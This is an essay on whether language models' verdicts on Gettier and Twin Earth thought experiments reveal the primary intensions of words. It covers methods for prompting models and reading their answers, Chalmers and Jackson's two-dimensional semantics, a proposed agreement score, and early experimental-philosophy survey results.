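# Language models' verdicts on thought experiments as evidence of what their concepts cover

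## Thought experiments, concepts and how a language model is asked

Philosophers often test what a word covers by describing an imaginary situation, called a scenario, and asking whether the word applies to something in it. The answer is called a verdict. Researchers can give the same scenarios to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two scenarios from the twentieth century show what philosophers hoped to learn from verdicts.

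### Smith's coins and Twin Earth

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) attacked a definition of knowledge that many of his colleagues accepted in some form. On this definition, a person knows something exactly when it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Gettier described two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither fact. His belief is true and justified, but Gettier judged that Smith does not know it, because it is true of the coins in his own pocket and he based it on the coins in Jones's.

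Edmonds (2024), in *Thought experiment 3*, describes this as the typical reaction. If the verdict is right, justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. Gettier explicitly assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. A philosopher who rejects either assumption can reply that Smith's belief was never justified, so the story is not a counterexample to the definition.

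Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid its English speakers call "water" fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound from H₂O, with a long formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, XYZ is indistinguishable from water. Putnam's verdict was that XYZ is not water in the sense in which people on Earth use the word.

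He then moved the story back to 1750, when no one on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam held that the first man's word "water" still applied to H₂O and the second man's to XYZ. A speaker's psychological state therefore does not by itself settle what the word applies to, or as Putnam put it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Philosophers call this view externalism. Sarah Sawyer, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, says of her profession that "we're all externalists now", as quoted by Edmonds in *Thought experiment 6* (2025). Surveys are needed to find out whether people outside philosophy share either verdict.

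### What a verdict is evidence of

A term's extension is the set of things it applies to. Extension alone does not capture meaning, as Putnam's standard example shows. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. Then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they plainly differ in meaning because they have different intensions. A term's intension is a function I that gives its extension I(w) in each possible world w, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The term's ordinary extension is the value of I at the actual world. The two phrases have the same extension in the actual world but different extensions in any world containing an animal that has one organ without the other.

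Treating a word's extension as a set is an idealisation, as Putnam admitted, because most words have borderline cases and sets do not. The word "concept" is even less precise than "extension". It usually refers to whatever guides a person in applying a term, and Twin Earth suggests that this may not determine the term's extension without some help from the person's surroundings.

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, explained how to find out a speaker's intension, using the example of a linguist who studies German by questioning a man named Karl. One dictionary entry translates *Pferd* as "horse" and a rival entry as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no animal that the linguist could show Karl will decide between them. The philosopher W. V. Quine, as Carnap read him, concluded that there was no fact about which entry was correct. Carnap replied that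 the linguist should describe a unicorn and ask Karl whether he would call it a *Pferd*. Karl's answer is evidence for one entry and against the other, just as an answer about a real animal would be. Carnap allowed any case that can be described without contradiction, including cases that the laws of nature rule out.

Carnap also saw that the procedure would sometimes produce no answer. Karl has almost no trouble saying which animals now alive are human, but he may be unable to say whether a creature halfway between man and dog, or man and hawk, is human, because he has never had reason to make up his mind. Carnap concluded that the intension of the word is then not quite clear even to Karl.

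Gettier's argument uses verdicts in what philosophers call the method of cases. *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases* (Sękowski, 2022) describes the method as proposing a theory of a concept, looking for counterexamples, and giving up the theory on finding a genuine one. In the coins case, the theory is that knowledge is justified true belief, the scenario describes a justified true belief, and the verdict is that this belief is not knowledge.

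Everything then depends on the verdict, and philosophers disagree about what supports it. Critics of the method assume that people accept the verdict only because it strikes them as right. Max Deutsch, whose view Sękowski examines, points out that Gettier gave a reason for it, namely that the facts that led Smith to his belief are not the facts that make it true. But that reason yields the verdict only with the further premise that a person knows something only if some of the facts that led her to believe it also make it true. Sękowski argues that such premises also rest on intuitions. The disagreement affects how to interpret a language model's answer, because a model can give a verdict with a fluent justification, and one may be sound even if the other is not.

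Philosophers also disagree about what verdicts show. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, note that some take verdicts about knowledge to show only how people use the word "knowledge" or which concept of knowledge prevails, while others hope to learn what knowledge itself is. Experimental philosophers, who study philosophical questions with scientific methods, often collect verdicts from many people by questionnaire. The most cautious reading of a language model's verdicts is that they are evidence of how it applies the word "knowledge".

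### Getting a verdict out of a model

Carnap's paper contains an early design for the experiment. He imagined a robot with three inputs: one for a term, one for a description of a kind of object, and one that let it look at real objects. It could answer yes, answer no or abstain. An investigator could question the robot, as the linguist questions Karl, or calculate its answers from the blueprint. Carnap thought calculation was the more powerful method where it was possible. Researchers generally use questioning to get a language model's verdicts.

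Researchers do this with a prompt, the text given to the model. For Gettier's case, the prompt might contain the story of the coins followed by the question, "Does Smith know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket? Answer yes or no." The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one is selected and added to the text, and the process repeats. A researcher can let the model write its answer, usually several times, and read the results, or look at the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer should begin. If "yes" has probability 0.2 and "no" has 0.6, then "no" has three quarters of the two answers' combined probability. The remaining 0.2 is on other openings, such as "Well" or "It".

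A model's likeliest first token can differ from the answer it goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two by giving six models multiple-choice questions about public issues. They differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals to answer, but a considerable share were not. These models are old now, and the problem shrank with size, but it also appears in later work. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten models predict how particular people would answer political surveys, then relabelled the answer options or reversed their order. They measured agreement across these changes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read first-token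 probabilities, 0.74 when they restricted the model to the listed options, and 0.76 when they let it write freely and classified the text afterwards. Predicting someone's survey answers is a different task from judging a thought experiment, but the fault lies in how the answer is read, so it would affect verdicts too.

A more radical alternative is to measure the model's probabilities directly, without asking it a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) distinguishes asking a model about a piece of language from measuring the probability the model assigns to it. In Smith's case, the direct method would compare the probabilities of "Smith knows" and "Smith does not know" as continuations of the story.

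Some of the newest models give researchers less choice in how to ask. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, developers cannot turn off the model's reasoning before it answers or supply the opening words of the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the always-on reasoning. With such models, it is most practical to collect written answers from repeated runs.

### What else can move the answer

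Besides the scenario and the question, a model may receive standing instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that developers can place before the user's message. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models say who was at fault in disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of the verdicts overall, with 11% changing for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1. Chance accounts for some of this, since the models contradicted themselves on about 8% of disputes when nothing had changed. The models also chose among five verdicts, which leaves more room for change than a yes-or-no question. But random variation cannot explain the whole effect, because GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four when the same prompt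 was repeated, yet its verdicts changed the most when the instructions moved.

Instructions can also assign the model a persona. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o blamed the narrator of a dilemma more under every assigned persona than without one, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator less when given one. There may be no neutral prompt, because leaving out the persona can also affect the verdict.

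Random sampling is easier to deal with. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token i the score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1; a higher T makes the other tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.4, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got the same verdict in three consecutive runs on 96.1% of disputes with GPT-4.1 and 86.6% with DeepSeek V3. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found a little variation even at temperature zero, which should remove it.

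The usual remedy is to repeat the question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) treats each session with a model as one participant in a study, clears the conversation before the next, and runs ten sessions per condition. Unlike ten human participants, who have different histories, the ten sessions all sample the same model. Nine "no" answers out of ten therefore estimate how often that model answers "no" to that prompt.

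Writing out reasoning before answering can also change a model's verdict. Madur put 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning switched on and switched off (or, for one model, set to a minimum). Between 1% and 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The ethical theory that the model named in support of its verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, which is a reason to record verdicts and justifications separately. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. The two results are compatible because Madur used newer models and compared majority votes over three answers to two-way questions, which evens out chance variation. Both studies tested moral judgments, and verdicts about knowledge or water may not change by the same amounts.

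### Goals stated in words

This matters for artificial intelligence because people state goals in words. A goal term is a word for what an AI system should bring about, protect or avoid, and it must keep referring to the intended things as the system learns more about the world. On Putnam's account, "water" has this kind of stability. A speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, and chemistry later allowed people to correct such mistakes without changing what the word applied to.

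Suppose a hospital gives a system the goal of keeping patients alive. The system at first assumes that a beating heart and a working brain always go together, so either serves as a sign of life. Then it learns that ventilators can keep a heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. The wording of the goal hasn't changed, but a system that goes by the heartbeat will now act differently from one that goes by the brain. Carnap's remarks about "human" raise a further worry, that a term with almost no borderline cases among things that exist today can have many among things that might exist later. A goal that uses such a term can therefore look precise until a case arises to which it doesn't clearly apply.

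Scenarios let someone look for such trouble in advance. The question is whether language models' verdicts on scenarios are stable and discriminating enough to approximate a term's primary intension, the rule that fixes what the term picks out depending on how the actual world turns out to be.

We can address that question without deciding whether language models understand language. Carnap defined a speaker's intension for a word as the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. This is a disposition to respond, and Carnap brought in the robot partly to show that the notion makes no psychological assumptions. The probability a model assigns to an answer likewise describes its output. If a model puts a probability of 0.9 on "no" after the story of the coins, it takes a separate argument to show that the model is 90% confident that Smith lacks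 knowledge. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that language models may plausibly have degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive and the usual experiments might fail to measure them even if they exist.

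## Primary intensions and how verdicts reveal them

Twin Earth raises a problem for Carnap's view that each word has a single intension. If a possible world is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ, it can seem right either to say that "water" applies to that liquid or to say that it doesn't, depending on how one supposes the world to be.

### Two ways of supposing that the lakes hold XYZ

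If chemists announced that they had been wrong, and that the liquid in our lakes, rivers and taps has always been XYZ rather than H2O, the sensible conclusion would be that water is XYZ, not that there has never been any water. But if the chemists are right that the liquid is H2O, and Putnam is correct, then XYZ would not have been water even if it had filled the lakes. It would only have looked and behaved like water.

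The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson explain the difference by giving a term two intensions. The primary intension gives the term's extension in each world considered as actual, which means as a way our own world may turn out to be. The secondary intension gives its extension in each world considered as counterfactual, which means as a way things might have been, with the facts about our own world held fixed. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) sets out this account and calls the two "epistemic" and "subjunctive" intensions. Jackson calls them the A-intension and the C-intension.

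In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers lays out the two functions for "water" in a grid. Each row is a supposition about what our lakes actually contain, and each column is a possible world. Each cell gives what "water" picks out in that world, given that supposition.

| Supposed to be actual | In a world with H₂O in the lakes | In a world with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O in the lakes | H₂O | H₂O |
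| XYZ in the lakes | XYZ | XYZ |

Our lakes contain H₂O, so the secondary intension of "water" is the top row, with H₂O in both cells. The primary intension is the diagonal, where the world supposed to be actual is also the world being described. It gives H₂O for the H₂O world and XYZ for the XYZ world. The right-hand column therefore has both answers about the XYZ world, XYZ if that world turns out to be ours and H₂O if it is only counterfactual. The secondary intension depends on what chemists find in the lakes, but the primary intension does not, because it already contains an answer for each possible finding.

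Putnam's story differs from either supposition because a single world contains both liquids, on separate planets. Someone told only that she lives in such a world cannot work out what water is until she learns which planet she is on. Chalmers therefore marks a person and a time as the "center" of each world, and one supposes that one is that person at that time. Roughly, the primary intension of "water" picks out the clear, drinkable liquid that the person at the center is acquainted with. If the center is on Earth, that liquid is H₂O and the distant liquid is not water, but if the center is on Twin Earth, it is XYZ. So when a person or a language model hears Putnam's story and answers that XYZ is not water, the answer fits both intensions and does not distinguish them.

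### The two questions

To tell them apart, the wording has to make clear how to take the scenario. For the primary intension, the question begins "if it turns out that":

*If it turns out that the liquid in our lakes is and always has been XYZ, is that liquid water?*

For the secondary intension, it begins "if it had been that":

*If it had been that the liquid in our lakes was XYZ, would that liquid have been water?*

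Chalmers offers both forms as rules of thumb for finding the value of an intension. A person answers the first by accepting the supposition for the sake of argument and reasoning as if she had just read it in a reliable newspaper. She answers the second by keeping her beliefs about the actual world and using them to describe a different one. The phrase "and always has been" rules out a story in which someone drained the lakes last night and refilled them. The description should also avoid the word under test and its near relatives, because a writer who mentions "the water on Twin Earth" has already assumed an answer.

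One can easily ask a third question by accident, namely what people there would call "water". People on Twin Earth would call XYZ "water", but that is a fact about their language, and Chalmers warns against confusing it with the primary intension. Suppose that in some world "1" is a name for 3 and "2" is a name for 7. The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is false as people use it there, but supposing that our world contains such people gives no reason to doubt that one and one make two. Similarly, if a prompt asks a model what the word "water" refers to on Twin Earth, a correct answer of "XYZ" is not evidence for either intension of our word.

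### Terms whose intensions coincide

For many terms the two questions always get the same answer. Chalmers's examples include "circular" and "the inventor of the zip". He contrasts the second with "Julius", a name philosophers stipulated for whoever in fact invented the zip. If it turns out that the outlaw Ned Kelly invented the zip, he is both the inventor of the zip and Julius. If Kelly had invented it instead, he would have been the inventor but not Julius, because "Julius" still refers to whoever actually invented it. The description and the name therefore have the same primary intension but different secondary intensions. "The discoverer of water" is a mixed case. It can pick out different people in different counterfactual worlds, but its two intensions still differ because it contains the word "water".

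Chalmers gives consciousness as a further example in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. Something can look like water without being water, but it is hard to make sense of something that feels exactly like consciousness to its subject and is not consciousness. Actual cases of consciousness don't seem to have a hidden nature that the imagined cases could lack. When a sentence's primary and secondary intensions coincide, it is true of a world considered as actual exactly when it is true of the same world considered as counterfactual.

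"Knowledge" plausibly belongs with "circular" here. If it turns out that someone has reasoned about coins and jobs just as Gettier's Smith did, he doesn't know his conclusion. If someone had reasoned that way, he would not have known it either. The two questions about "water" have different answers because the word applies to whatever shares the hidden nature of the liquid around us, and people had to discover that nature. The verdict on Smith depends on what is true, what he believes, and how his reasons connect with the truth, all of which the story supplies. No discovery about real cases of knowledge seems likely to overturn it. Chalmers lists "believe", "friend" and "action" among the ordinary words for which the two answers are the same, and "know" seems closely related to "believe". But a philosopher who thinks that knowledge has a hidden nature, to be found by studying animals and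 people as chemists studied water, would expect the two answers to differ in some scenarios.

A Gettier case tests which conditions a belief has to meet to count as "knowledge", and the grammatical mood of the question should make no difference. A Twin Earth case instead tests whether the application of "water" depends on what is actually in the speaker's surroundings, which only the pair of questions can show. A system that answered "not water" to both would match the secondary intension but get the primary one wrong, because it would be treating "water" as another name for H₂O, whatever chemists might find.

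The expected answer to the primary question is also less contested than the expected answer to the counterfactual one. Chalmers finds it far from obvious that Putnam and Kripke were right about the counterfactual case, and says someone could defend the view that water might have been XYZ, though he accepts the usual verdict for the sake of discussion. A model's "yes" to the counterfactual question is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a "no" to the question about what might turn out.

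### From ideal verdicts to the primary intension

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Jackson, Chalmers and David Lewis all use the framework to isolate an a priori aspect of meaning, where "a priori" means knowable without relying on evidence from experience. The fullest argument that verdicts can reveal this aspect is in Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*. In outline:

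1. Someone who has a concept and reasons well can tell what it applies to, given enough information about the actual world. For most concepts, the information need not use the word in question.
2. She can do the same with information about other ways the world might turn out, since her reasoning does not depend on the information's being true.
3. If her verdict relies on some further fact from experience, that fact can go into the description.
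4. Once the description D is full enough, her verdict S relies on no outside evidence, so she can know a priori that if D, then S.
5. The primary intension of a term is the pattern of such conditionals across all the ways the world might turn out.

It follows that the verdicts she would give under ideal conditions fix the primary intension.

Chalmers and Jackson support the first two steps with Gettier's other well-known story. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. A reader who has the concept of knowledge can see, without experiments or a definition of knowledge, that Smith does not know the "either-or" claim. Four decades of attempts had produced no definition that philosophers generally accepted. Chalmers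 and Jackson conclude that definitions should be tested against verdicts on cases, not the other way round. Jackson is slightly more hopeful than Chalmers that a good finite definition might still be found.

The third step matters to anyone who writes scenarios. "If a glass contains H₂O, it contains water" cannot be known a priori, because it leaves out what fills the lakes, how the stuff behaves and what it looks like. Once those facts are added, the reader can judge the conditional without relying on anything she learned elsewhere. A few sentences are enough for the Barcelona story, but a scenario for "water" that describes only a glass leaves out too much, and a respondent will fill the gap with what she already believes about lakes.

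In the fifth step, idealised verdicts fix the primary intension almost by definition. Idealised verdicts are those a speaker would give after unlimited, error-free reflection on a fully described scenario. Chalmers (2011), *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, defines the primary intension of an expression for a person as a function from scenarios, or complete ways the world might be, to extensions. For each scenario, the function gives the extension she would judge the expression to have, supposing that the scenario is actual, if she were ideally rational. Critics who accept this definition can still deny that ideal reflection would reach a single verdict on each scenario, or that the verdict would be independent of experience.

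No one can carry out the ideal procedure, because a full description would cover every particle, every conscious experience, and the reader's own place in the world. Chalmers and Jackson picture a person using a machine that stores all this, does the calculations, and shows her the look, behaviour and composition of anything she points it at. Real verdicts come from people reading short stories. Chalmers allows that a partial description can replace the full one if the thinker can take it in and it settles the matter by itself. We can test whether a story settles the matter by adding details and seeing if the verdict changes. In the Barcelona story, the verdict would change if we added that Smith had secretly tracked Brown to Spain, but not if we added the colour of Jones's front door.

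Chalmers also gives a version that does not use the notion of the a priori. In this version, a sentence S is true at a scenario if an ideally rational version of the speaker would assign S a high conditional probability given the full description D, and false if that probability would be low. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout for Chalmers's later book, writes this probability as p*(S|D), where the asterisk marks the idealisation. The probability a language model assigns to an answer after reading a scenario does not measure an ideal reasoner's degree of belief, although the two look similar.

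### What Block and Stalnaker deny

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker attacked this programme in a 1999 article, and Chalmers and Jackson wrote their paper partly in reply. Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded. Block and Stalnaker imagine people on Twin Earth who have a complete physical description of boiling H₂O. These people use "boiling" for a process in XYZ, so they would say that if there were H₂O behaving like that, it would not be boiling. Block and Stalnaker infer that no one can derive facts about boiling from physics by reasoning alone. Chalmers and Jackson answer that "if there were" introduces a counterfactual, so the sentence bears on the secondary intension, whereas the argument from idealised verdicts concerns what to conclude if the description turns out to be true of one's own surroundings. That reply seems right, and it shows how easily even specialists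 can confuse the two wordings.

Block and Stalnaker also look for a definition of "water" that would justify the step from physics. They show that one candidate, "the unique waterish stuff around here", fails because two different liquids might fill our lakes in roughly equal amounts. Chalmers and Jackson agree that it fails. They say that if the two liquids were equally common, we would conclude that there were two kinds of water, but if one was dominant and the other occurred only in small pockets, we might count only the dominant one. To reach these conclusions, Chalmers and Jackson use the ability that their argument requires, which is the ability to give verdicts on described cases.

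A more serious worry is that armchair verdicts may draw on what the person has learned about the world. Block and Stalnaker write that our reasoning about such cases relies on theories and methods "that we have absorbed through our scientific culture". For instance, someone brought up to expect simple explanations may count one kind of water where another person would count two.

Chalmers and Jackson reply with a dilemma about E, the background belief that the world is fairly simple. The speaker can still say what would be water in a scenario where the world is not simple. If E influences her verdict even there, it cannot justify the verdict, because she is supposing that E is false. E can only have helped cause her to have the concept she has. If E influences her verdicts only about scenarios where the world is simple, then a full description of such a scenario already implies E, and she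 can derive E from the description instead of relying on her prior belief. Either way, the justification of her verdict does not depend on her having learned E from experience.

The reply is a good defense of the a priori status of the conditionals. Its concession that experience can shape which concept a person ends up with matters more to anyone who collects verdicts. If experience can do this, two people with different histories may give different verdicts without either making a mistake. The same would hold for two language models trained on different texts.

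In Block and Stalnaker's remaining examples, scientific discoveries forced people to decide how to use a word. Chemists found that "jade" covered two different substances, and speakers decided that there were two sorts of jade. When doctors found that several diseases lay behind a common set of symptoms, "rheumatism" became a name for the symptoms, though it might have become a name for the most common of the diseases. Block and Stalnaker argue that people who know the language can't always tell in advance what to say in such cases. Chalmers and Jackson reply that some of these decisions reveal a tacit understanding that speakers already had, while in others the concept was indeterminate and people refined it. "Rheumatism" may be a case of the second kind.

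This reply could explain away any example unless there is a way to tell the cases apart. Chalmers later supplied one. Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. Shown a tidy, unmarried man of 25, he protests that bachelors must be over 30. He may always have used the word that way, or he may have just changed its meaning to save his claim. It depends on what he would have said beforehand if someone had described such a man and asked him to suppose that the description was true. If he would already have denied that the man was a bachelor, his later judgment was "prefigured", and he has an unusual concept. If not, it was "postfigured", and the meaning has changed, provided Fred is fully rational throughout. One could test a language model in the same way by asking for its verdict on a possible discovery in one session and reporting the discovery as fact in another. A mismatch could mean that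 the meaning had changed or that the model had reasoned badly, and the test would not show which.

### Different speakers, and rules that finite answers cannot fix

Primary intensions belong to speakers, so the same word may have several. When the astronomer Leverrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus, he could know a priori that Neptune, if it exists, disturbs that orbit. His wife couldn't know this a priori, because she knew only that "Neptune" was the thing her husband was looking for. Chalmers and Jackson allow the same variation for "water". A city-dweller may use the word for what comes out of taps, and someone who lives by a beach may use it for what is in the sea. Their verdicts will differ if taps and seas turn out to contain different liquids. *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* objects that the account doesn't take such variation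 seriously enough and doesn't explain why it can be rational for scientists to change what a term means. The paper argues that the purpose for which people use a term is part of its meaning, at least for biological kinds.

Chalmers and Jackson can reply that the conditionals exist for each speaker even if speakers differ, and this is enough for their argument. But if speakers differ, a word may not have a single primary intension, so anyone who claims that some verdicts approximate one needs to specify which speaker or group it belongs to. A term's purpose may also help settle verdicts that its past use does not. Two doctors who agree on every fact about a patient may disagree about whether he has a "disease" because one is deciding on treatment and the other is counting cases.

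Saul Kripke raised a deeper objection in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose a person has never added any number as large as 57. All her sums so far fit addition, but they fit equally well a rule on which she adds the numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise answers 5. Nothing in her past answers shows which rule she has been following. Her dispositions to answer new questions do not settle it either, since they include dispositions to make mistakes and are finite, as some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies.

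The part of Kripke's challenge about mistakes also applies to Carnap's procedure. Chalmers gives the example of someone who adds 36 and 27, gets 73, and would get 73 whatever scenario she was considering. If her intension simply records her dispositions, then what she means by "36 + 27 = 73" makes it true for her in every possible case, but the sentence is false. Chalmers therefore asks what she *should* say, or would say if she reasoned ideally. This remedy faces Kripke's challenge in another form, because calling 73 a mistake presupposes that she meant addition, and the verdicts were supposed to show what she meant.

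Chalmers accepts much of this. He says the idealised account is no longer an operational definition of meaning, and he declines to decide whether ideal reasoning explains meaning or meaning explains ideal reasoning. He needs only that we have some grasp of what a person should say before we have a theory of it. He also admits that the method assumes the meanings of the words used to describe the scenarios. This is related to Quine's argument that different assignments of reference can always fit the same behaviour.

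So verdicts alone cannot establish a primary intension, but they can be evidence for one if the investigator already has a working grasp of the language of the descriptions and of what counts as an error. Even then, infinitely many functions agree with any finite set of verdicts. Scientists face the same problem when they fit curves to measurements, and they handle it by preferring simple curves and testing them on new points. The sensible precaution is to state the range of cases over which a proposed intension has been tested and to claim nothing beyond it.

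### Carnap's robot, and a language model in its place

Idealisation also separates the primary intension from Carnap's intension, which was a disposition to apply a word. Chalmers points out that Carnap's method could not find the secondary intension of "water" in someone who had never heard of H₂O. She would have no disposition to identify water as H₂O in every world. If the investigator tells her to treat each case as actual, the method can find something like the primary intension, but with her mistakes left in. Carnap's question to Karl about the unicorn does not have this problem, because the look of the animal was supposed to settle whether it was a horse or a unicorn.

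In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Bradley Allen of the University of Amsterdam proposes building Carnap's robot out of a language model. The prompt contains a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and the model states whether the individual falls under the concept. Allen wants to help people who propose new or revised definitions. They could compare what a definition would cover with the facts in a public database such as Wikidata, then correct the database where the two disagree.

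Allen defines an intension as a function from possible worlds to extensions. The definition doesn't specify whether the worlds are considered as actual or as counterfactual, so Allen's intension is neither primary nor secondary. In practice, the wording of the prompt would determine which way they are considered. The choice may make no difference for "planet" under an explicit definition, but it would for "water". A prompt about "water" would have to describe the individual's surroundings as well as the individual, since a flask of XYZ is water in some surroundings and not in others.

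The definition in the prompt makes a bigger difference. Carnap's robot received a term and applied it in its own way, whereas Allen's version also receives a definition. Suppose it receives the definition "knowledge is justified true belief" and the story of Smith's coins. The correct output is that Smith has knowledge, because his belief meets the definition. A model that answers "no" has either misapplied the definition or set it aside in favour of its own use of the word. That is a fault for Allen's purpose, but it is the interesting result if the aim is to find out how the model itself applies "knowledge", and a prompt with that aim should leave the definition out. Allen notes that the method also depends on trusting the model to capture the meaning of a concept, which raises the disputed question of whether a model's words refer to anything.

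### Measuring agreement with a primary intension

Idealised verdicts cannot be obtained and no finite test can cover every scenario, so a test can at most assess whether a model's verdicts come close to a primary intension within limits. The definition below is a working proposal for that purpose and is not taken from Chalmers or Jackson.

Choose a term, a speaker or group whose concept is in question, and a range of scenarios, for example "liquids that a household might contain". Take n scenarios from the range and give each a weight wᵢ according to how much it matters, so that the weights add up to 1. Ask the question in its "if it turns out that" form. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model's verdict on scenario i matches the idealised verdict and 0 if it doesn't. If ideal reflection would leave the scenario undecided, only "undecided" counts as a match. The agreement is

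A = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

A body of verdicts approximates a primary intension to degree A, over that range and with those weights. If the model answers each question several times, mᵢ can be the share of its answers that match.

One example is a system that applies "water" only to H₂O, however the scenario describes the lakes. The idealised verdicts in the table are assumptions for illustration. Most follow from the rough account of the primary intension above, and the ninth is the least certain.

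| Scenario, supposed to be actual | Liquid in question | Idealised verdict | System's verdict | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rain has filled a barrel | The rain | Water | Water | 1 |
| 2. Someone has filled a glass from the tap | The contents of the glass | Water | Water | 1 |
| 3. Snow has melted in a pan | The contents of the pan | Water | Water | 1 |
| 4. A bottle contains olive oil | The oil | Not water | Not water | 1 |
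| 5. A can contains petrol | The petrol | Not water | Not water | 1 |
| 6. Our lakes have always held XYZ | The XYZ | Water | Not water | 0 |
| 7. Our lakes hold H₂O, those of a distant planet XYZ | The XYZ | Not water | Not water | 1 |
| 8. Our lakes hold H₂O and XYZ in equal amounts | The XYZ | Water | Not water | 0 |
| 9. Our lakes hold H₂O, with a few small pockets of XYZ | The XYZ | Not water | Not water | 1 |
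| 10. Our lakes have always held XYZ, and a laboratory has made a flask of H₂O | The H₂O | Not water | Water | 0 |

With equal weights of 0.1, A is 0.7. If everyday liquids matter most, the first five scenarios might get a weight of 0.16 each and the others 0.04 each, which raises A to 0.88. Reversing those weights, to reflect a worry about surprising discoveries, lowers A to 0.52. The verdicts are the same in all three calculations, so an agreement score means little without the range and weights used to calculate it.

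The score also needs a baseline. With equal weights, a system that answered "water" to every scenario would get 0.5 here. If nine of the ten correct answers had been "water", it would get 0.9 without distinguishing between any of the scenarios. We therefore also need to check that verdicts change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when only the wording changes. The pattern of errors matters too, because this system's three mistakes all come from one rule, "water is H₂O whatever we find", and it would make the same mistake in any similar scenario. Another system could get the same 0.7 by missing three scenarios at random.

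Ten scenarios are also very few. If they were an equally weighted random sample from a much larger range, seven matches would give a 95% confidence interval for true agreement of about 0.35 to 0.93. Adding scenarios narrows that interval, but calculating any score also requires idealised verdicts, which no one can give. Researchers therefore have to use a substitute, and the obvious candidates are the considered verdicts of real people.

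## What people say about Gettier and Twin Earth cases

Philosophers have often written as if everyone shared "our" intuition that Smith lacks knowledge or that XYZ is not water. Since 2001, experimental philosophers have given such cases to students, online workers and volunteers in several countries. Their results are the closest thing we have to a human standard for judging a language model's verdicts. People from different cultures often give similar answers, but those answers depend on the version of the case they read and the options they can choose from.

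### Culture and the Gettier verdict

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave undergraduates at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He is unaware that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. *Knowledge Judgments in "Gettier" Cases* (Turri 2014) reports that about 25% of students with Western backgrounds attributed knowledge to Bob, compared with more than half of those with East or South Asian backgrounds. This suggested that the philosophers' verdict, that Bob lacks knowledge, might depend on cultural background.

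Later studies did not find that difference. Turri's *A conspicuous art* reports that the South Asian group contained only 23 students, 61% of whom said that Bob really knows. With so few people, the true figure could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. When other researchers gave the same story to American undergraduates, and Turri gave a modified one to residents of the United States and India, only around 20% said that Bob knows. Stich has also changed his assessment. *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), which he wrote with Machery and others, describes a growing consensus that the verdict may be universal for at least some Gettier cases, partly because the team had found it in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States.

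### Gettier cases that look like knowledge

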